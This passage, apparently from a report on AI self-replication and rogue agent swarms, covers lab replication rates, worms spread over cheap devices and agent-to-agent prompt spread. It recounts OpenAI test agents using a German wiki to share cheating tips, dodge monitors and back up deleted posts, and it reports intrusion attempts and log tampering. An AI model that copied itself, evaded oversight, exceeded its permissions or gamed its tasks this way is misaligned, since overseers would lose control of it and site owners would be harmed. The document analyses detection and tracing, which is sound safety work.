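| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights instead, because their own weights stay on their companies' machines. Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures how well it can set up another model on a server it has broken into.

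Most of the improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6 gained control about as often and usually completed the task. Refusals were not much of a barrier, because rewording the task could get around them, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

The new copies could also attack other servers. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second server and 6% against a third, again without refusals. In a separate demonstration on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times in a row in 2 hours 41 minutes. After the first prompt, nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

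A population of copies grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removes it. If a copy makes n attempts and each succeeds with probability s, this means

ns > 1.

At a success rate of 19%, a copy needs at least six attempts, and at 6% it needs 17. Air and colleagues put each replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts in sequence would take 8.5 to 17 hours. They compare this speed with the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intruder.

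The comparison makes growth look easier than it would be. Each test server had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the prompt included the flaw's location. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to search for vulnerable servers with suitable chips. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it.

A worm built at the University of Toronto needs fewer such servers. According to CleverHans, the researchers' website, the worm's model fits on one graphics chip, and machines too weak to run it send their queries to compromised machines that can. The worm can therefore spread to many machines while copying the model's weights to only a few. It reached nearly three quarters of a simulated company network within seven days, according to FoxxeLabs' *Self-Propagating AI Worms and Autonomous Attacks*.

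### Fifteen television boxes

Anthropic has tested whether small models could spread without data-centre chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Zhou and Freeman also split Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion weights, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. An instance producing 10 tokens a second would write that many in under an hour.

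In the experiment closest to real spreading, a worm started on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and had to reach the others. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026).

Copies in these experiments could also leave notes that helped later copies do better without anyone retraining the weights. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for their successors, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

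Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had "engineered" it to succeed. Much of this is fair, because GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and spread a different model with only 8 billion weights. The target machines also let anyone in without a login, which is why the researchers themselves call the result an upper bound, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

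Kurtzer's objection is weaker against the Palisade tests, because models in those tests broke in and copied their own weights. However, the tests used servers with powerful chips. Neither study had a model break into cheap devices and run itself on them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate, and say that replicators built on small models may be possible soon afterwards.

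### Sessions that a provider hosts

An agent can open more sessions of a hosted model without moving any weights. Those sessions run on the provider's chips, so the provider can close the account or stop the processes. Companies already do this to human customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance.

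The provider first has to notice, which may be hardest when the unauthorised sessions are inside an AI company, where agents use its chips every day. METR examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It concluded that agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", but that one would probably fail if the company investigated or tried to shut it down, according to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*

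An AI could have a reason to spread even if it had no wish to survive. In a podcast episode about the report, Wiblin explains that companies train models to solve problems by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power is useful for almost any problem. In *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, Vermes quotes METR as expecting rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

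The Hugging Face incident supports both parts of METR's assessment. OpenAI took more than a week to discover its agents' role, but the attack faded once many of the agents stopped running.

### Text that spreads from agent to agent

Instructions can spread between AI agents without their own weights, accounts or chips, because the agents already have them. For this to happen, each agent must read text that others can write, follow the instructions in it, and copy them to a place where other agents will read them. Three Israeli researchers demonstrated this in a laboratory in 2024 with prompts that led a model to repeat them in its output, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*.

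More recent experiments by Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, used the ordinary memory and coordination files that agents share. Gupta's *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* reports that some instructions still worked after passing through 20 agents in a row, but that a short warning in the system prompt reduced transmission to nearly zero. An instruction needs about a 97% chance of passing each step to have a roughly even chance of surviving 20 steps in a single chain (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

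Instructions on a public page need much less, because many agents may read the same text. If r agents read what one affected agent writes, and each adopts it and passes it on with probability q, the text spreads when

rq > 1.

If 200 agents read what each affected agent writes, a 1% chance of affecting each reader is enough for the text to keep spreading, since each affected agent then affects two more on average. A warning that reduces transmission to nearly zero may therefore protect a small team sharing a file but not a site with thousands of agents. Instances with the same weights and prompt will probably all be vulnerable to the same text, but a company that adds a good warning to their shared prompt protects them all.

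Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had conditions in early 2026 that could let such text spread. It had more than 770,000 registered agents, controlled by about 17,000 human accounts. *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* reports that researchers at Simula Research Laboratory found hidden instructions aimed at agents in 506 posts, or 2.6% of those they sampled. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed them on.

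The owner of such a site can delete the posts or close the site. But if agents have saved the text in their memories, they could post it again elsewhere. The agents' operators would then have to find and delete the saved copies, and a site like Moltbook could have thousands of operators.

### How large an unauthorised population could become

The most influential argument that rogue AI populations could become very large comes from METR (2024), which analyses "rogue replication" by agents that no person or organisation controls. These agents earn money, obtain chips and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to their reaching thousands or millions of "human-equivalents". It first thought they might struggle to earn enough, but then found many ways even fairly weak agents could make money.

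Rogue AI agents could make money from online scams, and METR thought authorities would find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of them, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. METR still considered a test threshold specific to this threat a lower priority than testing general autonomy. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped using self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. These decisions are not evidence that a population of rogue agents would stay small.

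Whether money limits a rogue population's growth depends on which model it runs. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for a chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B, and $5 to $8 an hour for a pair of the more powerful H100s. A rogue population that earned $100 million a year could rent between 5,700 and 11,400 of the cheaper chips all year. A model with a trillion weights needs eight accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each to hold one copy of its weights. These accelerators probably rent for more than H100s, but even at the H100 price, the same income would pay for only about 360 to 570 sets of eight. Each chip or set could run many instances at once. However, the rogue agents would have to earn the money without losing their accounts.

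In the scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, self-replicating AI systems emerge and spread from mid-2026. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months an AI swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked devices), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*.

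Sceptics think the models' size and the traffic they create would keep such populations small. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert says moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious, and that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present. The expert worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, so a copy could go unnoticed there.

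A model spreading between home devices would have less traffic of this kind to hide among. It would send large files between devices that normally have no contact, and internet providers could detect this and quarantine the devices, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. Copying would also be slow. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, growing from one device to two million would take 63 days, even if nobody intervened and there were always more vulnerable devices to find.

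Two million devices is a realistic number, because an ordinary botnet called Kimwolf infected more than that, most of them cheap Android boxes. In groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. But their combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100 chips, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet equals 1.7 million.

The two sides are partly describing different models. A large population of small models on hijacked devices looks increasingly possible, while a large population of the strongest models would need thousands of expensive chips that somebody owns and monitors. A population with little computing power could still do harm. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies would produce as much text as 5,200 instances running at 10 tokens a second. About 700 agents were enough for the attack on Hugging Face, but those agents were far more capable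 than Gemma and did not have to wait hours for each step.

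## Tracing agents through hosts, logs and identifiers

The services that connect agents also record the agents' activity. In late August 2026, outsiders used such records to uncover a group of agents that had written to one another on public wikis for weeks. Researchers believe this group is different from the one that attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents left about 18,000 posts, nearly all on one dormant German site. On September 4, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, published the findings with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

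### The message board on a German wiki

DSEWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* describes the agents' task as looking up US statistics, one question after another, with only seconds to answer each. The researchers think OpenAI let the agents read the web but not post to it. The agents got around that limit and used the wiki to share answers, tips for cheating and advice on avoiding human monitors.

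Some agents also tried to tamper with the site. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting research fellow at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt and that OpenAI disputed the description.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the agents' first test edits, on another wiki, to May 11 and their first posts on DSEWiki to May 24. On June 2 a human moderator removed the posts as spam. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or one every 47 seconds. When they saw the moderator deleting pages, they made backup copies and told one another where to find them. Activity stopped on June 22 and resumed briefly on July 1 and 2.

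It is still unclear how so many agents chose the same obscure site. Willison suggests that the agents were in training at the time, and that training may have taught later agents where earlier ones had found answers. If so, the site's address was encoded in the weights, and an agent could have gone there without searching. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation.

### How outsiders identified the agents

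Von Arx and her colleagues began looking for stray agents after the Hugging Face attack. They asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for kinds of websites where agents might be able to write, and then searched such sites. They used DSEWiki's edit history to rebuild pages that the moderator had deleted.

Four kinds of evidence pointed to OpenAI. The posts came faster than people could write them and dealt with the sort of narrow factual questions that AI companies use in tests. About half of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher" or "OAIResearchMar26". About 98.5% of the edits came from network addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity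 stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the wiki.

The names and addresses are weak evidence individually, because anyone can type "OpenAI" into a name field and Azure has many customers. The visits are stronger evidence, because an impostor would have had no obvious reason to stop just after OpenAI's staff took an interest. On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own.

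News reports gave different totals for the posts and names. TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* has the most exact figures, which describe the dataset the researchers released.

| Total | What it appears to cover | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names | Several wikis, May 11 to June 22 | noze |
| About 17,000 posts | DSEWiki alone | SiliconANGLE, ICTbusiness |
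| More than 15,000 edits | DSEWiki, as the researchers told Reuters | Seetharaman and Satter |
| 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 names | The released dataset, May 11 to July 2 | TechSpot |

Some reports, including *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, place all 18,000 posts on DSEWiki. The simplest explanation for the difference between the first two rows is that about a thousand posts were on other wikis. The dataset has 81% as many entries as the largest total and 84% as many names. The dataset and the largest total both average just under five posts per name, so the dataset looks like an incomplete record of the same activity.

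None of these figures is a count of agents. One agent could post under several names, and several agents could share a name. "Thousands of agents" is therefore only a reasonable guess based on the number of names.

### More sites, and other people's records

Once the dataset was public, volunteers used it to look for the same agents elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to an AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours, the agent found sites that the report did not mention, according to Axios. Others looked for identical strings of data posted at about the same time, or for questions as obscure as the wiki's, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

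By September 9, six groups of investigators agreed that the agents had used more than 10 further sites. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, report one count of 18 and another of 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up for a class in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and URL shorteners at two universities. The counts differ partly because people disagree about how much evidence is enough to link a site to the group. A long string of data that appears on two sites in the same week is good evidence, but a similar username could be a coincidence. Axios notes that most of the finds were small, and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

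One of the university services belonged to Vanderbilt, in Tennessee, and published statistics about its own use. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, agents requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. Those requests left the agents' queries about FBI crime data in a public log. The log also exposed one person's access key for the crime data.

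Agents also left traces in services they used only as tools. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied a security service that opens web addresses for its users and publishes a record of each scan. They collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. Some date back to March 6, two months before the first known wiki post, and weaker evidence goes back to November 2025. They linked part of this activity to the wiki group because the targets were the same, the tactics were similar, and one technique that appears in thousands of scans almost disappeared on the day posts to the wiki stopped.

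At three of the sites that the agents wanted data from, agents tried to break in when ordinary requests failed, although their tasks had nothing to do with security. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that these attempts succeeded, but they could see only the public scans. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported similar traces in a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to fetch pages.

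Finding an agent's traces does not prove that it colluded with others. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and found edits that OpenAI's agents had tried to make and notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool. The agents had also made millions of requests and may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had used its sites to coordinate, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

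### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Seetharaman and Satter's sources say OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before September 4 and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The timing of visits to the wiki suggests some staff knew as early as June. OpenAI has not said when it found out. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such events.

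On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which is voluntary and sets out which cases the company will report and what each report will contain. OpenAI released it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The company also began a wider review of its agents' activity. By September 9 it had found nothing as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, had still not heard from OpenAI.

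US law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. If OpenAI's staff understood the incident by June 22, the day the posts stopped, a 15-day deadline would have fallen no later than July 7. Whether the company met its deadline depends on facts that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has released, and on whether cheating on a wiki counts as a serious incident.

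### A provider's logs and accounts

Outsiders could connect the wiki posts to a cloud service and then, with some luck, to a company. The company that runs a model can trace much more, because all input to and output from a hosted instance passes through that company's machines. It can record which account or internal job started the instance, what the instance wrote and which tools it called.

To trace a post, an investigator starts with the website's log, which normally gives a time, a network address and the page requested. The provider then looks for a tool call that matches all three. Suppose 2,000 agents share one outgoing address and each makes a request every ten seconds. That is 200 requests a second, so a time recorded to the nearest second leaves about 200 candidates. The page requested will usually narrow these to one, and that agent's transcript shows what it was trying to do.

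METR (2026) and Redwood Research used records of this kind to trace messages in the July attack to the agents that wrote them. Nobody has been able to do the same for the wiki from outside. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep the information investigators would need and hand it over on request. It emphasizes tool use and chains of thought, which can reveal why an agent acted. In one example, an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system until it no longer worked. A record of the commands alone would show what broke the computer, but might not show what the agent thought it was doing.

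Providers keep and examine such records. OpenAI uses a model to review tens of millions of interactions with the coding agents its staff use, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. But the company did not apply its monitors to the July tests, and some agents in those tests altered parts of their own records. The log of an agent's actions should therefore be kept on a machine outside its sandbox, where the agent cannot edit it. Tracing can also fail because providers delete many records after a set period, and some business customers arrange for them to keep no conversations at all.

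### Counting data centres and checking customers

Investigators who do not know which provider to ask can start from the hardware, because only a few companies have enough accelerators to run a large swarm of the strongest models. Large data centres are hard to hide because they take years to build and use as much power as a city. Epoch AI already tracks the biggest ones using satellite images and public permits.

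This kind of tracking can establish who has enough computing power for hundreds of thousands of instances of a frontier model. It cannot show what the chips are running, and it misses small groups. Eight accelerators can hold a trillion weights, and they fit in a single server that nobody could spot from the air. The server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four household ovens.

Cloud companies can also check who is renting their chips, much as banks have to identify their customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers verify customers' identities, watch for unusually large use of computing power, and report high-risk cases to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers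 and report some large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

AI companies have introduced some checks of their own. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use certain advanced models in their own software. Such checks make it harder for a criminal, or a rogue agent with stolen money, to open accounts in bulk. They are weaker against front companies, resellers and hijacked accounts, where the name on the account is real but belongs to someone other than the actual user.

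A customer identity check would not have helped in the wiki incident. Such checks are designed to keep out customers who shouldn't have access, but the agents' operator was OpenAI, a well-known company running them for a legitimate purpose.

### Checking where a chip is

Governments that restrict chip exports would like to know whether a chip is still in the country it was sold to. One method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. If the round trip takes t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no farther away than

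d = vt / 2.

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, round trip, it is at most 400 kilometres away. The limit is 600 kilometres if the signals travel at the full speed of light, for instance through the air. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer over fibre. Slow networks and busy machines only add delay, so they can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not closer. To pass the check with a chip in Beijing, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it on a computer in Singapore.

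In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that can estimate a chip's location from such delays. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. Voluntary software does little against smugglers, who will not install it, and chips already in use may lack the hardware for a reliable check.

Location checks also reveal little about agents. They could help an inspector find a stolen or smuggled cluster on which someone was running a swarm. But a person in one country can rent a chip in another, and an agent can act on websites anywhere regardless of where its chip is, so all of the chips behind the German wiki posts could have passed a location check.

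### Identifiers and signed requests

A website owner needs to know whether a visitor is an agent and whom to contact if it misbehaves. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as who deployed it and which incidents it has been involved in. Identifying the instance matters because all instances of a model share the model's name, so a site owner can't use that name to determine whether one agent made a hundred edits or a hundred agents made one each.

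An identifier is useful only if others cannot forge it. Websites can check this with digital signatures, using a general standard for signing web requests that internet engineers published in 2024. A signed visit goes as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard address on its own website.
2. When an agent requests a page, the operator's software signs the request with the secret key, including the name of the site and an expiry time.
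3. The site fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site knows which operator sent the request, and can admit the agent, limit what it does or turn it away.

The expiry time stops someone from recording a signed request and resending it a week later. OpenAI has since 2025 signed requests from ChatGPT's agent, which browses the web for users. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks such signatures for its customers. The system was therefore in use while OpenAI's test agents were posting on the wiki under names they had made up.

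Signatures would have helped there if the software carrying the agents' traffic had added them automatically. The moderator who deleted the posts on June 2 could have learned that day that they came from OpenAI, and complained. Relying on agents to add their own signatures would be much less reliable, since an agent that wants to avoid attention could leave them out. The July agents signed some of their messages to one another, but with keys they had created themselves. Those signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not which company ran that agent.

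An agent that doesn't sign its requests is hard to tell apart from a human reader, whose browser doesn't sign anything either. A site that refused all unsigned requests would therefore turn away nearly all its human readers. Small or abandoned sites, which the agents preferred, probably won't check signatures anyway. Still, the Wikimedia Foundation has asked for something close to signing. It wants AI companies to run their systems so that non-profit site owners "can easily identify" them and decide how they may use the service. The companies with the largest swarms already know how to do this, so the request is modest.

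### Records that nobody reads

The evidence in these cases existed long before anyone used it. The first known test post on a wiki came 116 days before the researchers' report, and the scan records from March had been public for 201 days when Cable and colleagues published them. Stan (2026) points out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that no monitoring system found the wiki, and that outsiders found it by searching the web. DSEWiki's moderator had seen the posts, but they looked like spam, which a moderator would sensibly delete.

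People inside a company may recognise the agents and still tell no one outside. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now has a process for staff to raise safety issues internally. That may shorten the time between the first sign and a decision, but the company still decides whether to publish, and it has the most to lose from doing so. A legal deadline for disclosure would do more, and so would a duty to tell the owners of affected sites, who could then save logs they would otherwise routinely delete.

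Some records will be gone before anyone looks for them. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes an investigation by Asymmetric Security, a forensics company, that traced agents to 55 sites between March and September 20. The company also found signs that agents had tried to erase records of their activity. Copies kept by several unrelated services offer some protection, since an agent would have to alter all of them. The wiki, the university log and the scan service each recorded a different part of the same group's work.

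### Models with no provider

Provider logs, customer checks and the operator's signatures all depend on a company's cooperation. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no such company is involved. The computer's owner can choose not to keep logs, and the developer who published the weights cannot see who is running them.

The sites that such an agent visits will still record what it does. Edit histories log changes regardless of who runs the agent making them, and investigators could match phrases and questions across sites as they did in September. They would have more trouble identifying the operator from a network address. The Azure address led to a large company with lawyers and a press office. An address on a home network might belong to the agent's operator, or to someone whose television box had been hijacked without their knowledge, in which case the trace would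 end there without identifying the operator.

Tracing therefore works best against the swarms with the most capable models and the most computing power, at least while those models need data-centre chips. It is much less effective against small models spread over many private machines.

### The cost to people's privacy

The logs that make agents traceable also contain their users' private information. A record of everything an assistant does for someone may include medical questions, passwords and letters to a lawyer. The longer a provider keeps such records, the more a thief, a court or a curious employee could read.

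Searching the logs for misconduct adds to the intrusion because real cases are rare, so most flagged conversations will be innocent. Suppose a provider scans 100 million conversations, of which 100 involve agents colluding. If the monitor catches all 100 but also flags one innocent conversation in every thousand, it will raise about 100,100 alarms, and only one in 1,001 will be correct. Staff who read every flagged conversation will read about 100,000 innocent ones. OpenAI avoids much of this problem when it monitors its own tests, because they don't involve customers' conversations. The German wiki and the Hugging Face attack both came from a company's internal work, so monitoring that work is the most urgent, and it is also the least intrusive.

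Identifiers can be less revealing than logs if they name the operator and not the user. A site owner could see that a request came from a company's agent number 48,213 and quote that number in a complaint. Only the company could look up whose task it was, and the law could require a court order before the company told anyone else. Car number plates work roughly this way. But if an agent kept the same number across many websites, those sites could combine their records to build a profile of the agent's user, so the company would need to give the agent a different number for each site. Investigators tracing an agent across sites would then have to ask the company to connect the numbers.

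## Robots, sensors and surveillance networks

An agent that works only online leaves its traces in logs, but a robot also drains its battery and passes cameras that people can use to find it. An AI system with access to the same cameras could use them to follow people and to steer machines that have no direct link to one another.

### What connects the robots in a fleet

Robots of one make can share weights, just as instances of a language model do, so a software update can spread what one robot learns to the whole fleet. By December 2026 Amazon had a model with 62 billion weights running on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site. Boston Dynamics (2026) advertises that once one of its Atlas humanoids has learned a skill, customers can easily deploy that skill to all their other Atlas robots.

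Data also flow from the robots back to the maker. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre recorded ten minutes of uploads from a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. Every five minutes, the robot sent outside servers a report of about 4.6 kilobytes without notifying its operator. The report covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and which software services were switched on. The robot had cameras, microphones and a satellite positioning receiver, but the researchers could not confirm that it sent out sound or pictures. However, the abstract of a longer report, Mayoral-Vilches' *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), lists audio and visual data among what the G1 transmits.

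The measured traffic does not settle the question. A 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages about 123 bits a second, but the researchers measured about 1.03 million bits a second on the main connection. Unless that was a short burst, the status reports made up about one part in 8,400 of the traffic.

### Faults that reach many robots at once

A server that can command every robot in a fleet puts the whole fleet at risk if it checks identities badly. In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller, but DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and see floor plans of strangers' homes. According to a post quoted in Popular Science's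 *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the fault also gave control of the vacuums' movements and affected more than 10,000 of them. Azdoufal reported the fault, and DJI fixed it.

Other faults can spread without a server. In September 2025 the researchers Makris and Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in several of Unitree's humanoid and four-legged robots. It gave an attacker full control, and an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The published demonstration only restarted a robot. They had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. In August 2026 another researcher published two more flaws in a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid, one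 exploitable over Bluetooth. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes the fixed software versions as unverified.

Cutting the vacuums off from the internet would have protected them, because the fault was in DJI's servers. Cutting robots off from the internet would not stop an infection that passes between them by Bluetooth inside a sealed building. But Bluetooth usually reaches only tens of metres, and robots are still rare. Around 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, more than 5,000 of them from Unitree, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). An infection could spread through a warehouse full of Unitree robots but would seldom reach the next city unless somebody moved an infected robot there.

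Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to keep Unitree robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. But a robot with no outside connection cannot download software fixes. US regulators faced the same conflict in July 2026, when the FCC (2026), which approves electronic devices for sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. The security agencies behind the decision warned that attackers could take control of the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans. The FCC still let models it had already approved receive software updates until at least January 2029, partly so that makers could fix security flaws, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*.

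The agencies' evidence included an intrusion into as many as 7,000 robots in American homes, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). This appears to be the DJI case, in which the 7,000 vacuums were spread over 24 countries, so the American number was probably much smaller. The ban depends on where a robot was made, but an American-made robot with a badly protected server would be open to the same attack.

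### Cameras as a channel between machines

Two robots that work in the same place could still communicate with every radio switched off. For example, one robot could send a four-bit message by putting a box in one of 16 bays, and any robot that saw the box could read it if both knew the code. An instance with access to the warehouse's video could read the same message from another continent.

Cameras also let one instance direct machines that cannot communicate with one another. It could order a delivery robot through one account and a driverless car through another, then watch video of the street to time their movements. Each company's logs would show an ordinary job. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the German wiki involved robots, so investigators have not seen this happen.

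An AI system could follow a person by combining footage from surveillance cameras, cars and drones with phone locations, which data brokers sell. It would need access to those sources, but in July 2026 AI agents found working logins that people had left exposed online. Some cameras don't even require a login. In December 2025 the journalist Jason Koebler reported that at least 60 people-tracking cameras made by Flock Safety, an American surveillance company, were streaming openly on the internet. His post is reproduced in *Flock Has a Powerful New AI Tool for Police* (lamplighter, 2026).

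### How joined-up surveillance was by late 2026

Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles and read their number plates. Thousands of agencies search the resulting shared database, according to DeFlock The USA's *One Camera Network, Thousands of Police Logins* (2026), a page from a group that campaigns against the cameras. The network also records pedestrians and includes drone footage, and both police and private customers can search it (Hively, *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, 2026).

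Flock has built an AI tool, OS Investigate, that can connect vehicle sightings with arrest records, emergency calls and commercial identity databases. *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*, whose reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. Fourteen of the ready-made searches they examined need no number plate, name or physical description. An officer instead enters a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the tool returns people or vehicles that match. It can then add addresses, relatives and phone numbers. Flock says the tool is still in testing.

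Such links can be wrong, because two cars that often appear together may belong to strangers. Police also run searches that don't involve serious crime. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports, from logs of 1,200 searches, that officers used a "loitering" label to find footage of people in cars and on foot.

Face recognition is widespread, but its legal limits vary. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025. Since February 2025, EU law has barred police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as looking for missing people. Face recognition is good for following people but not robots, which have no photograph in a police database. To find a robot, software would have to search video for its shape, much as Amazon's Ring doorbells can search for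 a lost dog.

Drones are easier to identify than walking robots. Since 2023, US rules have required most drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position and the position of their operator or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal, but only the authorities can look up the registered owner. These rules cover aircraft, so humanoid robots do not have to broadcast anything.

No single organisation holds all these records. Police forces and private customers hold footage from their own Flock cameras, householders control their doorbells, and phone companies know which mast a device is using. Coverage is thin on country roads and inside private buildings, and it can shrink. US states have begun to ban or restrict number-plate readers (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*).

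### A humanoid robot walks out of a laboratory

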